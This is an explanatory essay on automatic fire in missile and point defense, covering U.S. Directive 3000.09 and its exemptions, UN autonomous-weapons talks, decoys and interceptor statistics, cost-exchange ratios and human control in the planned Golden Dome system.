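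Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and again before it enters service. The directive exempts human-supervised systems from this review if they select targets "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption covers only systems that defend a manned installation, or a manned platform such as a ship from on board, and that do not select humans as targets. The two kinds of attack correspond to the two reasons to automate, which are the speed of incoming weapons and their number. Phalanx had been in service for 32 years when the directive was issued, so the directive mostly put an existing practice into writing.

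The exemption removes only the extra approval. These systems still go through the ordinary procurement process, a legal review and realistic testing, and the armed services must certify that operators have been trained. The design must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify how much judgment is appropriate or require anyone to approve each target.

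### What the 2023 version added

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. The new text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the exemption but changes its terms:

- The targets must be "materiel", meaning equipment. This replaces the ban on selecting humans.
- The weapon no longer has to stand at the installation or on the platform it protects. The text now covers "networked defense", so a launcher some distance away can qualify.
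- A new clause exempts operator-supervised systems that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels.
- Officials must document why a system qualifies for an exemption, before development and again before it enters service.

Outside the exemption, the 2012 text required all autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a timeframe that matched the commander's intentions. The 2023 text also requires them to complete it within a geographic area that matches those intentions.

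Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the update, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. He added that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. That fairly describes the directive as a whole, but the exemption became wider. The clause on uncrewed vehicles omits "local defense" and "time-critical or saturation attacks", so on its face it covers an automatic gun on a drone boat even when an operator would have time to decide.

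The rule's restriction to "materiel" keeps an exempt system from selecting a person as its target, but it doesn't stop the system from shooting at a machine with people inside, such as a fighter jet. The U.S. Navy lists high-speed aircraft among the targets of Phalanx's automatic sequence.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to rewrite the directive (DefenseScoop, 2026). In a letter to the Pentagon that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how it would balance rapid adoption with preventing foreign manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". This is a sensible worry for point defense, since an enemy who knows which tracks trigger automatic fire might try to make a friendly aircraft's track look like one of them.

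The deadline passed, and no new directive had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Russian-language outlet RTVI. On December 2, Vincent (2026) described the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* and mentioned no new directive either. The 2023 exemption therefore still seems to be in force. A looser directive would probably change little for point defense, which already avoids the senior review, but it would matter more for weapons that still need that review.

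### What other governments and campaigners accept

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, experts from its member states (128 countries, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026) agreed on a non-binding set of elements for a future instrument. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarized the text for delegates in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that the laws of war apply, and requires control and human judgment. It also requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

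An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), gives a better idea of what such control could involve. It defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Phalanx in automatic mode would probably count. The draft would have governments limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and make sure people could deactivate the weapon in time. Point defense can meet most of these limits quite easily. A Phalanx magazine, for example, holds only about 21 seconds of fire.

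According to the Post, as relayed by RTVI, American and Russian diplomats used the last day of talks to remove requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, along with a rule that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. Austria complained to the other delegations that a few countries had made fundamental changes at the last minute. If the rule on checking targets had covered point defense, it would have ruled out automatic mode and left only semi-automatic. It is less clear why point defense would need an exception from the predictability requirement, since the main argument for trusting it is that it responds predictably to a narrow class of targets.

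In November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but didn't settle whether it would be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused the word "negotiate". Most countries wanted binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

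Even the organizations that want a treaty leave room for point defense. In a 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", which are things that are military in themselves, such as an incoming missile. A bridge becomes a military objective only through its use by an army. The ICRC also wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

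Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A gun that fires only at missiles does not target people, but whether humans can meaningfully control it depends on what counts as meaningful control. Bode and Watts challenge the whole practice on that point.

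### Six conditions for automatic fire

The following list draws together the American directive, the UN drafts, the Red Cross's demands and the record of the systems, but no government or treaty body has adopted it.

1. There are only seconds to act. This is the directive's "time-critical or saturation" test. If a crew has several minutes and one target, asking for approval costs little and may prevent a mistake.
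2. Sensors can recognize the threat. The system needs a few measurable features, such as speed and course, that every real attack has and that harmless objects seldom have.
3. The target is an object. The directive, the Red Cross and the campaigners all draw this line, although the object may have a crew.
4. The place and the period have limits. The weapon defends one ship or base, and people switch on its automatic mode for a particular watch or raid.
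5. The cost of an error is tolerable. Someone has to compare the harm from a wrong shot with the harm from a missile that gets through.
6. A human can stop it. The 2023 directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The first condition, a shortage of time, is the reason to automate. The other five determine whether automating is safe enough, and meeting the first doesn't make up for failing them. The Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 had ten seconds to decide, by Iran's account, but they could not identify their target because their radar was pointed the wrong way.

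The exemption largely assumes that the second condition holds. For other autonomous weapons, the senior officials must verify that the way a system selects targets accounts for risks to non-targets. Local defense systems skip this check but still undergo the ordinary tests. This makes sense if missiles are easy to tell from everything else, but it makes much less sense near an airport, where civilian aircraft are also flying.

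In practice, the sixth condition's "able to stop it" can mean being able to prevent the next shot. A tank's crew can switch off its active protection system but has no time to cancel an individual shot, and armies have accepted these systems anyway. Preventing the next shot is good enough if one wrong shot does limited harm, so a system whose individual shots can't be cancelled has to do better on the fifth condition.

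### Why a missile cannot hide what it is

The second condition holds up well against missiles because the features that reveal a missile are the ones it needs to hit its target. Its signature, the set of features that sensors can measure, includes its approach, speed and course. An attacker can repaint a missile or change its radio signals, but the missile must still approach the ship to hit it.

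Suppose a missile flying at 300 meters a second tries to look less threatening by flying at an angle to the direct line. Its closing speed is then

closing speed = speed × cos(angle)

At 60 degrees the closing speed falls by half, to 150 meters a second, but the missile would then take 184 seconds instead of 92 to arrive from the radar horizon at 27.6 kilometers. It would also still have to turn toward the ship at the end.

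An attacker could also use a slower weapon. A propeller drone flying at 50 meters a second at the same height would take more than nine minutes to arrive from the horizon. It might pass for a light aircraft, but the defenders would have time to look at it properly, perhaps with a camera. An attacker can therefore make a weapon harder to distinguish from an aircraft only by giving the defenders much more time to identify it. This no longer holds when many slow drones arrive together, because the crew must divide its attention among them.

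Stealth reduces the radar echo but can't remove it. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so the echo of an approaching missile grows very quickly. Between the horizon and the 3.6 kilometers at which Phalanx opens fire, it becomes

(27.6 / 3.6)⁴ ≈ 3,450

times stronger. A missile that reflects only a tenth as much as an ordinary one can get 44 percent closer before the same radar detects it, if the horizon is not the limit. That costs the crew valuable seconds and makes automatic fire more necessary. It doesn't make the missile look like something else once the radar has found it.

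An attack must have these features, but a harmless aircraft, such as a jet returning low and fast to its carrier, can also have the same signature as a missile for a while. Checking for the features therefore helps much less with preventing false alarms than with preventing missed attacks. Automatic fire is safest where hardly anything friendly flies like the incoming weapon, as when defending a base against mortar rounds.

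### How many mistakes are tolerable

The 2023 directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. It does not require the lowest possible risk, which it notes a weapon could reach by never firing. A simple comparison gives a starting point for deciding what level is acceptable.

Suppose a crew has no time to check a track. If the track is a missile, shooting it down saves *D* lives. If it is a harmless aircraft, shooting it down kills *H* people. Firing then costs fewer lives on average when the chance that the track is a missile exceeds

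*H* / (*H* + *D*)

The two missiles that hit USS Stark killed 37 sailors. If the harmless aircraft is a jet with a crew of two, the threshold is 2/39, or about 5 percent. If it is an airliner carrying 290 people, as Iran Air 655 was, the threshold is 290/327, or about 89 percent. The same gun and computer may therefore be acceptable in the open ocean but not under an air route.

Armed forces are stricter than this formula. In 2003, nine of Patriot's 11 engagements were against real missiles, or 82 percent, far above a 5 percent threshold. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory still called the rate of friendly fire unacceptable. One reason is that a military can't operate effectively if its pilots are afraid to fly past its own defenses. Another is that the formula assumes a choice between firing now and not firing at all. If the crew can wait 20 seconds, check the track and still stop a real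 missile, waiting is better almost regardless of how likely the track is to be a missile.

However, delay also carries risks. A Pentagon memo of September 28, 2026, meant to speed up approval of counter-drone systems, tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo does not change the rules for firing them.

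### Whether human control is still real

Bode and Watts, by contrast, argue that decades of accepted automation have made human control nominal. Operators remain formally responsible but have little influence over a specific attack, and because nobody objects, this reduced role becomes the normal standard for other weapons too. On this view, governments have grown used to Phalanx, and their acceptance of it doesn't show that it is right.

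An official statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* attributes to Directive 3000.09 the position that "a human operator has always been in the loop". "In the loop" usually means that a person approves each attack, so anyone who relied on the statement would think operators had more control than the directive requires.

The best reply is that people can control which kinds of targets a system fires at without controlling each shot. Aegis crews, for example, have real influence over what the ship does because they write, test and revise their doctrine.

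But the reply depends on the conditions, and these can change while a system's official status stays the same. Patriot in 2003 is an example. It would have formally met the terms of the exemption had the directive existed, because it was a supervised system defending bases against ballistic missiles and other weapons that left little time to respond. Its crews had accepted the automation much as Bode and Watts describe. Yet with some 41,000 friendly sorties flown, its computer could not reliably tell threats from friendly aircraft, and the consequences of errors had become far too serious. Its operators also had no part in writing the rules, so it is hard to say that they had exercised their control earlier.

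So Bode and Watts are right that acceptance can outlast the reasons for it. They are less convincing if they mean that all automatic defense makes human control meaningless, because the Aegis crews' choices do affect which objects the ship shoots at. The difference is whether someone rechecks the conditions when the surroundings change. The 2023 directive partly provides for this. It requires the armed services to watch for changes in the operational environment that call for new testing, and it requires commanders to use each weapon consistently with its design and its operators' training. Neither rule guarantees that a battalion officer will notice on a busy night that there are now many friendly aircraft in the sky.

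Their warning about precedent also applies to the clause on uncrewed vessels. If a drone boat is attacked with nobody nearby, stopping the missile saves no lives directly, so *D* is zero and the threshold rises to 100 percent. If only lives count, no risk of hitting a crewed aircraft is then justified. The boat may be valuable, and losing it may endanger others later, but these are weaker reasons for automatic fire than protecting a destroyer with 300 people on board. The directive puts both kinds of vessel on the same list of exemptions.

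## Why defense near the target works better than interception in space

Missile defense needs sensors that can recognize the threat. Point defense meets this condition fairly well, because a missile about to hit a ship is hard to disguise when it needs its speed and course to reach the ship. Long-range defense has more trouble, because a balloon released beside a nuclear warhead coasting through space keeps the same speed and course as the warhead, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

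An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies in three phases. In the boost phase, its engines burn for three to five minutes. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space, which takes 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometers, and lasts less than a minute. These figures come from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop North Korean missiles.

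### Why a balloon can imitate a warhead

At a distance *r* from the center of the earth, gravity gives every object the same acceleration:

acceleration = *GM* / *r*²

where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the mass of the earth. The object's own mass does not appear in the formula. In space there is no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a balloon weighing half a kilogram stays beside a 500-kilogram warhead for the whole midcourse phase.

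The balloon also has to resemble a warhead to radar and infrared sensors. A warhead is about a meter long, and a balloon of metal-coated plastic can give a similar radar echo. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like the empty ones. The missile's last stage and other debris travel along the same path. The interceptor's infrared sensor first detects these objects as points of light about a minute before the collision, and it cannot distinguish their shapes until the last few seconds.

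Decoys of this kind seem to be within reach of any country that can build an ICBM. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) argues this about North Korea, and US intelligence agencies reached a similar judgment in 1999. Outsiders know the physics well, but they have little direct evidence about North Korea's decoys and don't know how good they are. In June 2024 North Korea claimed to have tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but South Korean video suggests that the test failed.

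An attacker could also block the radars that track warheads. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometers would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometers across, which some of these radars could not penetrate.

An interceptor could avoid the decoys by hitting the missile in the boost phase, before it releases them, but no such system exists today. It would also have little time, since North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds. If the defender needs the first 60 seconds to detect the launch and respond, an interceptor averaging 5 kilometers a second can travel 550 kilometers before the missile's engines stop. Its launcher would have to be within that distance of the interception point, which would be over China for many North Korean launch sites.

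### What the atmosphere does to decoys

Air slows light objects much more than heavy ones of the same size. The deceleration is

deceleration = *ρv*²*CA* / (2*m*)

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *C* a number that depends on the shape, *A* the area facing forward and *m* the mass. At an altitude of 80 kilometers, a cubic meter of air weighs only about 0.02 grams. But at 7 kilometers a second, even this thin air pushes on an object one meter across with a force of roughly 390 newtons, if *C* is 1. The half-kilogram balloon would slow by about 770 meters a second every second. The 500-kilogram warhead would slow by less than one.

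Once air drag slows the balloons, defenders can tell them from the warhead, but little time is left. The American Physical Society estimates that lightweight decoys can deceive a defense until the last minute of the flight, and perhaps until the last ten seconds. Heavier decoys keep up with the warhead for longer, but a missile can carry fewer of them.

If an interceptor launches with only ten seconds left and averages 2 kilometers a second, it can reach targets up to 20 kilometers away, so one site protects at most about 1,250 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States, roughly 8 million square kilometers, would take more than 6,000 sites. An interceptor can reach farther if it launches early and chooses its target on the way, but even then terminal defense covers only something like a city or a military base. This limit matters little for a ship, which has only itself to protect.

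### How many interceptors a salvo requires

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system the United States has deployed to protect its mainland from ICBMs. Each interceptor carries a kill vehicle, a small craft that destroys the warhead by steering into it. The system has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, the Obama administration capped the planned number at 30, then in 2013 restored the original plan of 44.

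Suppose that *n* warheads arrive, the defender fires *k* interceptors at each, and every shot has the same chance *p* of success. If the shots are independent of one another,

chance of stopping every warhead = [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ]ⁿ

The inner part, (1 − *p*)ᵏ, is the chance that all the shots at one warhead miss. With *p* at 56 percent, close to the success rate in US tests, four shots stop a single warhead 96 percent of the time. With four shots at each of ten warheads, the chance of stopping them all is about 68 percent.

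With seven shots at each warhead, the chance rises to 97 percent, but that takes 70 interceptors, more than the United States has. The 97 percent figure is correct only if the shots are independent. If all the interceptors share a design flaw, they may all miss for the same reason.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a flaw that makes every interceptor miss, and that each shot otherwise succeeds 80 percent of the time. A single shot then has a 56 percent chance of success (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56).

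| Shots per warhead | Interceptors for ten warheads | All ten stopped, independent shots | All ten stopped, possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.3% | 8% |
| 2 | 20 | 12% | 47% |
| 4 | 40 | 68% | 69% |
| 7 | 70 | 97% | 70% |

The shared flaw hardly changes the result for four shots, but it limits the value of buying more interceptors, since no number of them can raise the chance above 70 percent.

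A case from Saudi Arabia suggests that several interceptors can miss for the same reason. On November 4, 2017, a Patriot battery fired five interceptors at a Houthi missile aimed at Riyadh's airport. All five missed, and the warhead exploded at the airport. If each interceptor had an independent 56 percent chance of hitting, all five would miss about once in 60 attempts. The misses could have been bad luck, but a common cause seems more likely.

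Decoys are a bigger problem for the defender than unreliable interceptors. If each of the ten warheads comes with nine credible decoys, the defender faces 100 objects. Firing four shots at each would take 400 interceptors instead of 40, and the existing 44 could engage only 11 objects. If the defender fired one interceptor at each of 44 objects chosen at random, it would stop two or three of the ten warheads on average.

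The defender could save interceptors by firing one, checking whether it worked and firing again only if it missed. With at most four shots at each warhead, this takes an average of 1.7 interceptors per warhead instead of four, so ten warheads without decoys would take about 17. The midcourse phase is in principle long enough for this. But the US has never tested its system this way, and the system's sensors may not be able to show whether an interceptor has destroyed a warhead or a piece of the rocket.

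### What the tests have covered

The American Physical Society counts 11 successful interceptions in 20 tests of the midcourse system since 1999, or 55 percent. If that count leaves out the most recent success, in December 2023, the record is 12 in 21, or 57 percent. The early tests were particularly weak evidence. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), ten of them used prototypes, five of which missed. These ten tests also could not use the radars that would guide a real interception, because the radars were over the horizon.

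Later tests also avoided many of the difficulties of a real attack. Only two used a target with the range of an ICBM. In every successful test, the organizers chose a time of day when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. Any decoys they included were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and they programmed the interceptor to look for the difference. They have never tested the system against several missiles at once, and they have fired more than one interceptor at a target only once. That test, in March 2019, used two interceptors, according to Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*.

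The December 2023 test was mainly meant to show that an upgraded version of the system could engage threats faster, according to The War Zone's *This is exactly how the latest ballistic missile defense test worked*. The interceptor hit an intermediate-range missile, which is slower than an ICBM. The target used countermeasures, but The War Zone could not establish what they were.

The Missile Defense Agency, which develops these systems for the Pentagon, disputed the physicists' conclusions when the first edition of their study appeared, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The agency's record across all its programs is better. It reported that by 2021, 92 of 112 attempts to destroy a target by collision had succeeded (82 percent). This total includes Patriot's newer interceptors and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude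 Area Defense), an Army system that intercepts missiles near the end of their flight. The agency describes THAAD's record as perfect, which fits the view that interception near the target is easier, although the programs' tests were not equally difficult.

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, takes a middle position. In *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, it says the midcourse system can defend the country against a small number of missiles "employing simple countermeasures". But it complains that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than to imitate a real attack. The physicists likewise grant that the system may provide some protection against the simplest attacks. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether North Korea would launch only a few missiles with simple decoys, when a country that had spent decades building ICBMs would have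 good reason to do more.

The agency's director, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, told Congress in April 2026 that a new interceptor due in 2030 will carry several kill vehicles and that a new radar in Alaska can already help tell warheads from other objects (Collins, 2026). The extra kill vehicles will help, but the Pentagon plans to deploy only 21 of the new interceptors. Even if each carried five, they and the existing 44 interceptors would provide 149 shots, far fewer than the 400 in the example. Better identification of warheads would help much more, because a defender who could pick out the ten warheads would need only 40 shots. The agency plans to launch two prototype satellites for that purpose in 2029, so it evidently does not consider the problem solved.

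### How defenses did against Iranian missiles

Systems that defend smaller regions have faced a harder test in combat. On April 13, 2024, Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, along with drones and cruise missiles. Iran had given advance warning, which let Israel, the United States and other countries prepare. About half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own. Of the 60 or so that kept going, about ten hit their targets, and perhaps another ten landed too far away to count as hits. From these figures, the American Physical Society estimates an interception rate of 60 to 80 percent. In October, Iran fired more than 200 ballistic missiles. Fetter and Wright estimate an interception rate of 80 to 85 percent for one of that year's attacks.

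In the 12-day war of June 2025, Israel relied mainly on THAAD and its own Arrow system. A Patriot battery also defended Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar. DOT&E wrote that the battery "showed some capability" against a group of missiles, but that the Army does not give DOT&E the data it needs to assess Patriot.

All Israel News reported in March that Iran had fired more than 400 ballistic missiles at Israel in the 2026 war, and that an Israeli air force official put the interception rate at around 92 percent. If that rate applies to all of them, about 32 got through. Some hit Arad and Dimona after interceptors from David's Sling, an Israeli system for medium-range threats, missed. The official blamed "a series of malfunctions" but denied a systemic failure, since the same system had stopped the same type of missile before.

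Collins told Congress that American and Israeli defenses had defeated the Iranian attacks and saved thousands of lives. The rates that governments report for their own defenses call for some caution. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Global Missile Defense Race* database records what a state claimed separately from what outside evidence confirms. But even by the lowest of these estimates, the defenses stopped more than half of the missiles that reached them.

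Interception in space contributed to these results. Arrow 3 hits missiles outside the atmosphere, and so does the SM-3, an interceptor that American ships fired to defend Israel. An Israeli security official told the newspaper Calcalist that Iranian missiles should be intercepted outside the atmosphere, because David's Sling works lower down and scatters debris over Israel. Arrow can also hit a missile before the missile releases cluster munitions. So defense near the target is not always better, and its advantage is greatest against an attacker with good decoys.

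The Iranian missiles were also easier targets than ICBMs. They flew about 1,000 kilometers at about 3 kilometers a second, while an ICBM's warhead flies 10,000 kilometers or more at over 7 kilometers a second. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* therefore rejects these successes as evidence that a defense of the whole United States would work.

The consequences of a miss differ even more. A defense that stops each missile 92 percent of the time has only a 43 percent chance of stopping all ten in a salvo of ten (0.92¹⁰). If the warheads are conventional, the one or two that get through can kill people and destroy buildings, but the defense has still prevented most of the damage. A single nuclear warhead that gets through could kill a million people.

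The case for imperfect defense against nuclear missiles therefore rests partly on what it does before an attack. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that missile defense deters attacks and gives leaders time and options in a crisis. An attacker who might lose nine missiles out of ten could hesitate to launch just one. But the same doubt gives the attacker a reason to build more missiles or better decoys.

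### What each side has to pay

The cost-exchange ratio compares what the defender must spend with what the attacker spends to make that necessary. For a missile with *d* decoys,

ratio = *kc*(1 + *d*) / (*a* + *db*)

where *k* is the number of interceptors per object, *c* the price of an interceptor, *a* the price of the missile and *b* the price of a decoy. If the ratio is above one, the contest is offense-dominant, which means that adding attacking capability costs less than adding the defense to match it.

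A current midcourse interceptor costs about $70 million. Suppose the attacker pays the same for each missile and $100,000 for each decoy. Without decoys, the defender spends $280 million on four interceptors to stop one missile, or four times what the attacker spends. With nine decoys, the defender spends $2.8 billion while the attacker spends less than $1 million more, so the ratio rises to about 40. The missile and decoy prices are assumptions, but the ratio with decoys would still be above ten if the missile cost three times as much.

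A defense in orbit would need many more interceptors than there are missiles to stop, because each interceptor circles the earth and spends most of its time far from the launch site. According to the American Physical Society, a defender would need at least 1,600 interceptors to have a chance of stopping one Hwasong-18 in its boost phase, and about 16,000 for ten launched together.

Firing at an incoming missile can be reasonable even when the cost-exchange ratio is poor. Patel compares the cost with the damage averted, and by that measure spending $280 million to save a city is an easy decision. That comparison applies once an attack is under way, but the cost-exchange ratio matters over the years when both sides are still deciding what to build. A rich country can accept a bad ratio against a poor one for a long time, as the United States does against North Korea. That would be much harder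 against China, which may be building several hundred new missile silos. James Miller, a former Pentagon official, warned that plans for hundreds of American interceptors would encourage China to expand its nuclear arsenal.

Terminal defense can also have a poor cost ratio. If a defender fires two $50,000 Iron Dome interceptors at a $30,000 drone, the defender spends more than three times as much as the attacker. One David's Sling interceptor, which All Israel News prices at about $320,000, would cost nearly 11 times as much as the drone. Patel's answer, in his interview with CSIS, is to use the cheapest interceptor that can do the job and to rely on other measures as well as interception.

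Iron Dome saves interceptors by ignoring unguided rockets headed for empty fields. If 36 percent of rockets threaten populated areas, as in 2021, firing one $50,000 interceptor at each of those costs an average of $18,000 per rocket launched. Midcourse defense lacks this advantage, because a defender who can't tell a balloon from a warhead in space has to pay for shots at both.

A large enough attack can still overwhelm a terminal defense. According to Collins, THAAD crews used hundreds of interceptors to defend Israel. At the 2017 price of about $12.6 million each, even 200 interceptors cost about $2.5 billion, and factories need time to replace them. The Missile Defense Agency is developing a cheaper interceptor and plans to test a prototype in 2028.

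## Automatic engagement over wide areas and whole countries

When a defense can run out of interceptors, it matters which launcher fires at which missile. This choice doesn't arise with Phalanx, because it is a single gun on a single ship. Armed forces are now connecting radars, satellites and launchers across whole regions, so that a launcher can fire at a target its own radar has never detected. Lieutenant General John Rafferty of the US Army described the aim as "any sensor, best shooter", according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*.

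A network can catch mistakes that a single battery would miss. In 2003, a second sensor might have shown Patriot crews that the false track was not a ballistic missile. But if one crew labels a friendly jet hostile, the data link can also spread that mistake to crews far away, who may have no radar picture of their own to check it against.

Defending a whole country also means firing among its airliners. American air traffic controllers handle more than 40,000 flights a day. In 2003 Patriot fired on one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, and at that rate a nationwide system would fire on about two aircraft a day. The comparison is crude, because airliners follow known routes and broadcast their identity. Still, a system that fires automatically over a continent every day has to identify aircraft far more reliably than one that covers a battlefield for a month.

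### Matching interceptors to missiles

Engineers call the choice of shots the weapon-target assignment problem. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) describes it as allocating interceptors to incoming threats, within limits of geometry and time, so that the defense achieves as much as possible. In a simple version, the defender looks for the assignment with the lowest

expected damage = Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)

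where *V*ⱼ is the value of whatever missile *j* would destroy and *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that interceptor *i* stops it. The product covers only the interceptors fired at that missile.

Suppose two missiles threaten equally valuable targets, and launchers A and B have one interceptor each. A has a 90 percent chance of stopping the first missile and an 80 percent chance of stopping the second. B is farther away and less likely to stop either missile, with chances of 80 and 10 percent. If A fires at the first missile, where its chances are highest, B has to fire at the second, and the defense stops 1.0 missiles on average. If they swap targets, it stops 1.6.

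With two interceptors and two missiles, there are four possible assignments. With *n* interceptors and *m* missiles there are *m*ⁿ, so ten against ten allows 10 billion. For a defender with 20 interceptors, an increase from 10 missiles to 20 multiplies the number of assignments by about a million. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete, which in practice means nobody knows a method that quickly finds the best assignment in every case.

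Many systems therefore accept a good answer instead of the best one. A common shortcut assigns interceptors one at a time, each where it reduces the expected damage most. This is fast, but in the example it sends A to the first missile and produces the worse result. Better methods exist, and *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) lists an exact one whose title suggests that it solves large cases in seconds.

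The mathematics is therefore a weak reason to take people out of the decision, since a computer can propose a plan for a commander to approve. But the commander can't compare that plan with billions of others, and the plan goes out of date as the missiles move. People have more influence over the values *V*, and whoever sets them decides beforehand which cities and bases the system will leave undefended when interceptors run short.

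### Plans for Golden Dome

The most ambitious project of this kind is Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025. It is meant to protect the United States from ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles launched by North Korea, China or Russia. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* argues that existing homeland defenses, built to stop a small attack by North Korea or Iran, are no longer enough.

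The Pentagon has not published the design. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, called it a "system of systems" in Senate testimony (*Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein*, 2026). A group of companies is building the command software, which Guetlein has called the program's "secret sauce". It will combine data from sensors and interceptors that different services developed separately.

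Golden Dome's first two large tests focused on command and control. Guetlein's deputy said that the program wanted to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Guetlein has said little about the first test, in the fall of 2025, except that it hit its target. The second, in June 2026, was against drones and cruise missiles at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the system had "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" them.

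Hegseth did not say whether "autonomously" meant that nobody approved the shots or only that computers handled the intermediate steps. Guetlein said the test put more threats in the air than any previous test at White Sands, but called it a fraction of what the program aims to deliver by 2028. He plans a harder test in 2027. Success on a military range is useful evidence about the software, but much weaker evidence that it can pick out a cruise missile among airliners.

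The first stage, due in 2028, has a narrower purpose than Trump's order. According to the newspaper El Cronista, it is meant to deter a limited attack by a rogue nation or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The Pentagon will rely largely on weapons it already owns. This stage could consist of the interceptors in Alaska plus Patriot and THAAD batteries, according to Defense Daily. A second stage would add lasers and other new technology by 2035.

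Guetlein puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that meets the order's requirements, and attributes about 60 percent of that to interceptors in orbit. Without them the estimate falls to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026), but the system would no longer meet the requirements. Guetlein replied that CBO had not priced "what we're building". He has also told lawmakers that he won't put boost-phase interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable, so the estimates differ partly over whether to build them.

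### Who would turn on automatic fire

On September 14, 2026, Guetlein said that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerates "we can move more and more toward more and more automation." Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, object that this leaves open who determines that the threat has accelerated and which engagements the system would then handle by itself. An enemy who learned what triggers the shift toward automation might also trigger it deliberately.

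On an Aegis ship, the captain has the authority to activate doctrine. The Pentagon has not publicly named anyone with the same authority over Golden Dome. The journalist Aspen Pflughoeft reports that three combatant commands sit on an executive council that works with Guetlein, but helping to run the program is different from deciding when its weapons may fire automatically.

Guetlein's description also doesn't fit the first stage well. A decapitation strike would come as a surprise, so it would probably begin while the system was still in its peacetime setting. The officials authorized to change that setting could be among the targets.

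Supporters of automation answer that no human chain of command can act on thousands of tracks in the time available. Gopalaswamy and Dant accept this themselves. Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon research official, goes further. She thinks the command system must make decisions without human input, according to *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025). Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor that has proposed its own constellation of interceptors, takes a more moderate view. He told Defense One (2025) that people should move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", with two of them doing the work of a dozen.

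They are right about a mass attack. At ten seconds a track, one person would need more than five and a half hours to review 2,000 tracks. But the first stage is meant for small attacks. The same person could review ten warheads in 100 seconds, and the midcourse phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes. If each warhead came with nine decoys, the review would take nearly 17 minutes, so better sensors would do a lot to preserve human control. Earlier warning would help too. Retired Lieutenant General Sean Gainey wants more warning satellites for this reason, according to MeriTalk's *Golden Dome Technologies Could Reshape US Missile Defense, Retired General Says*.

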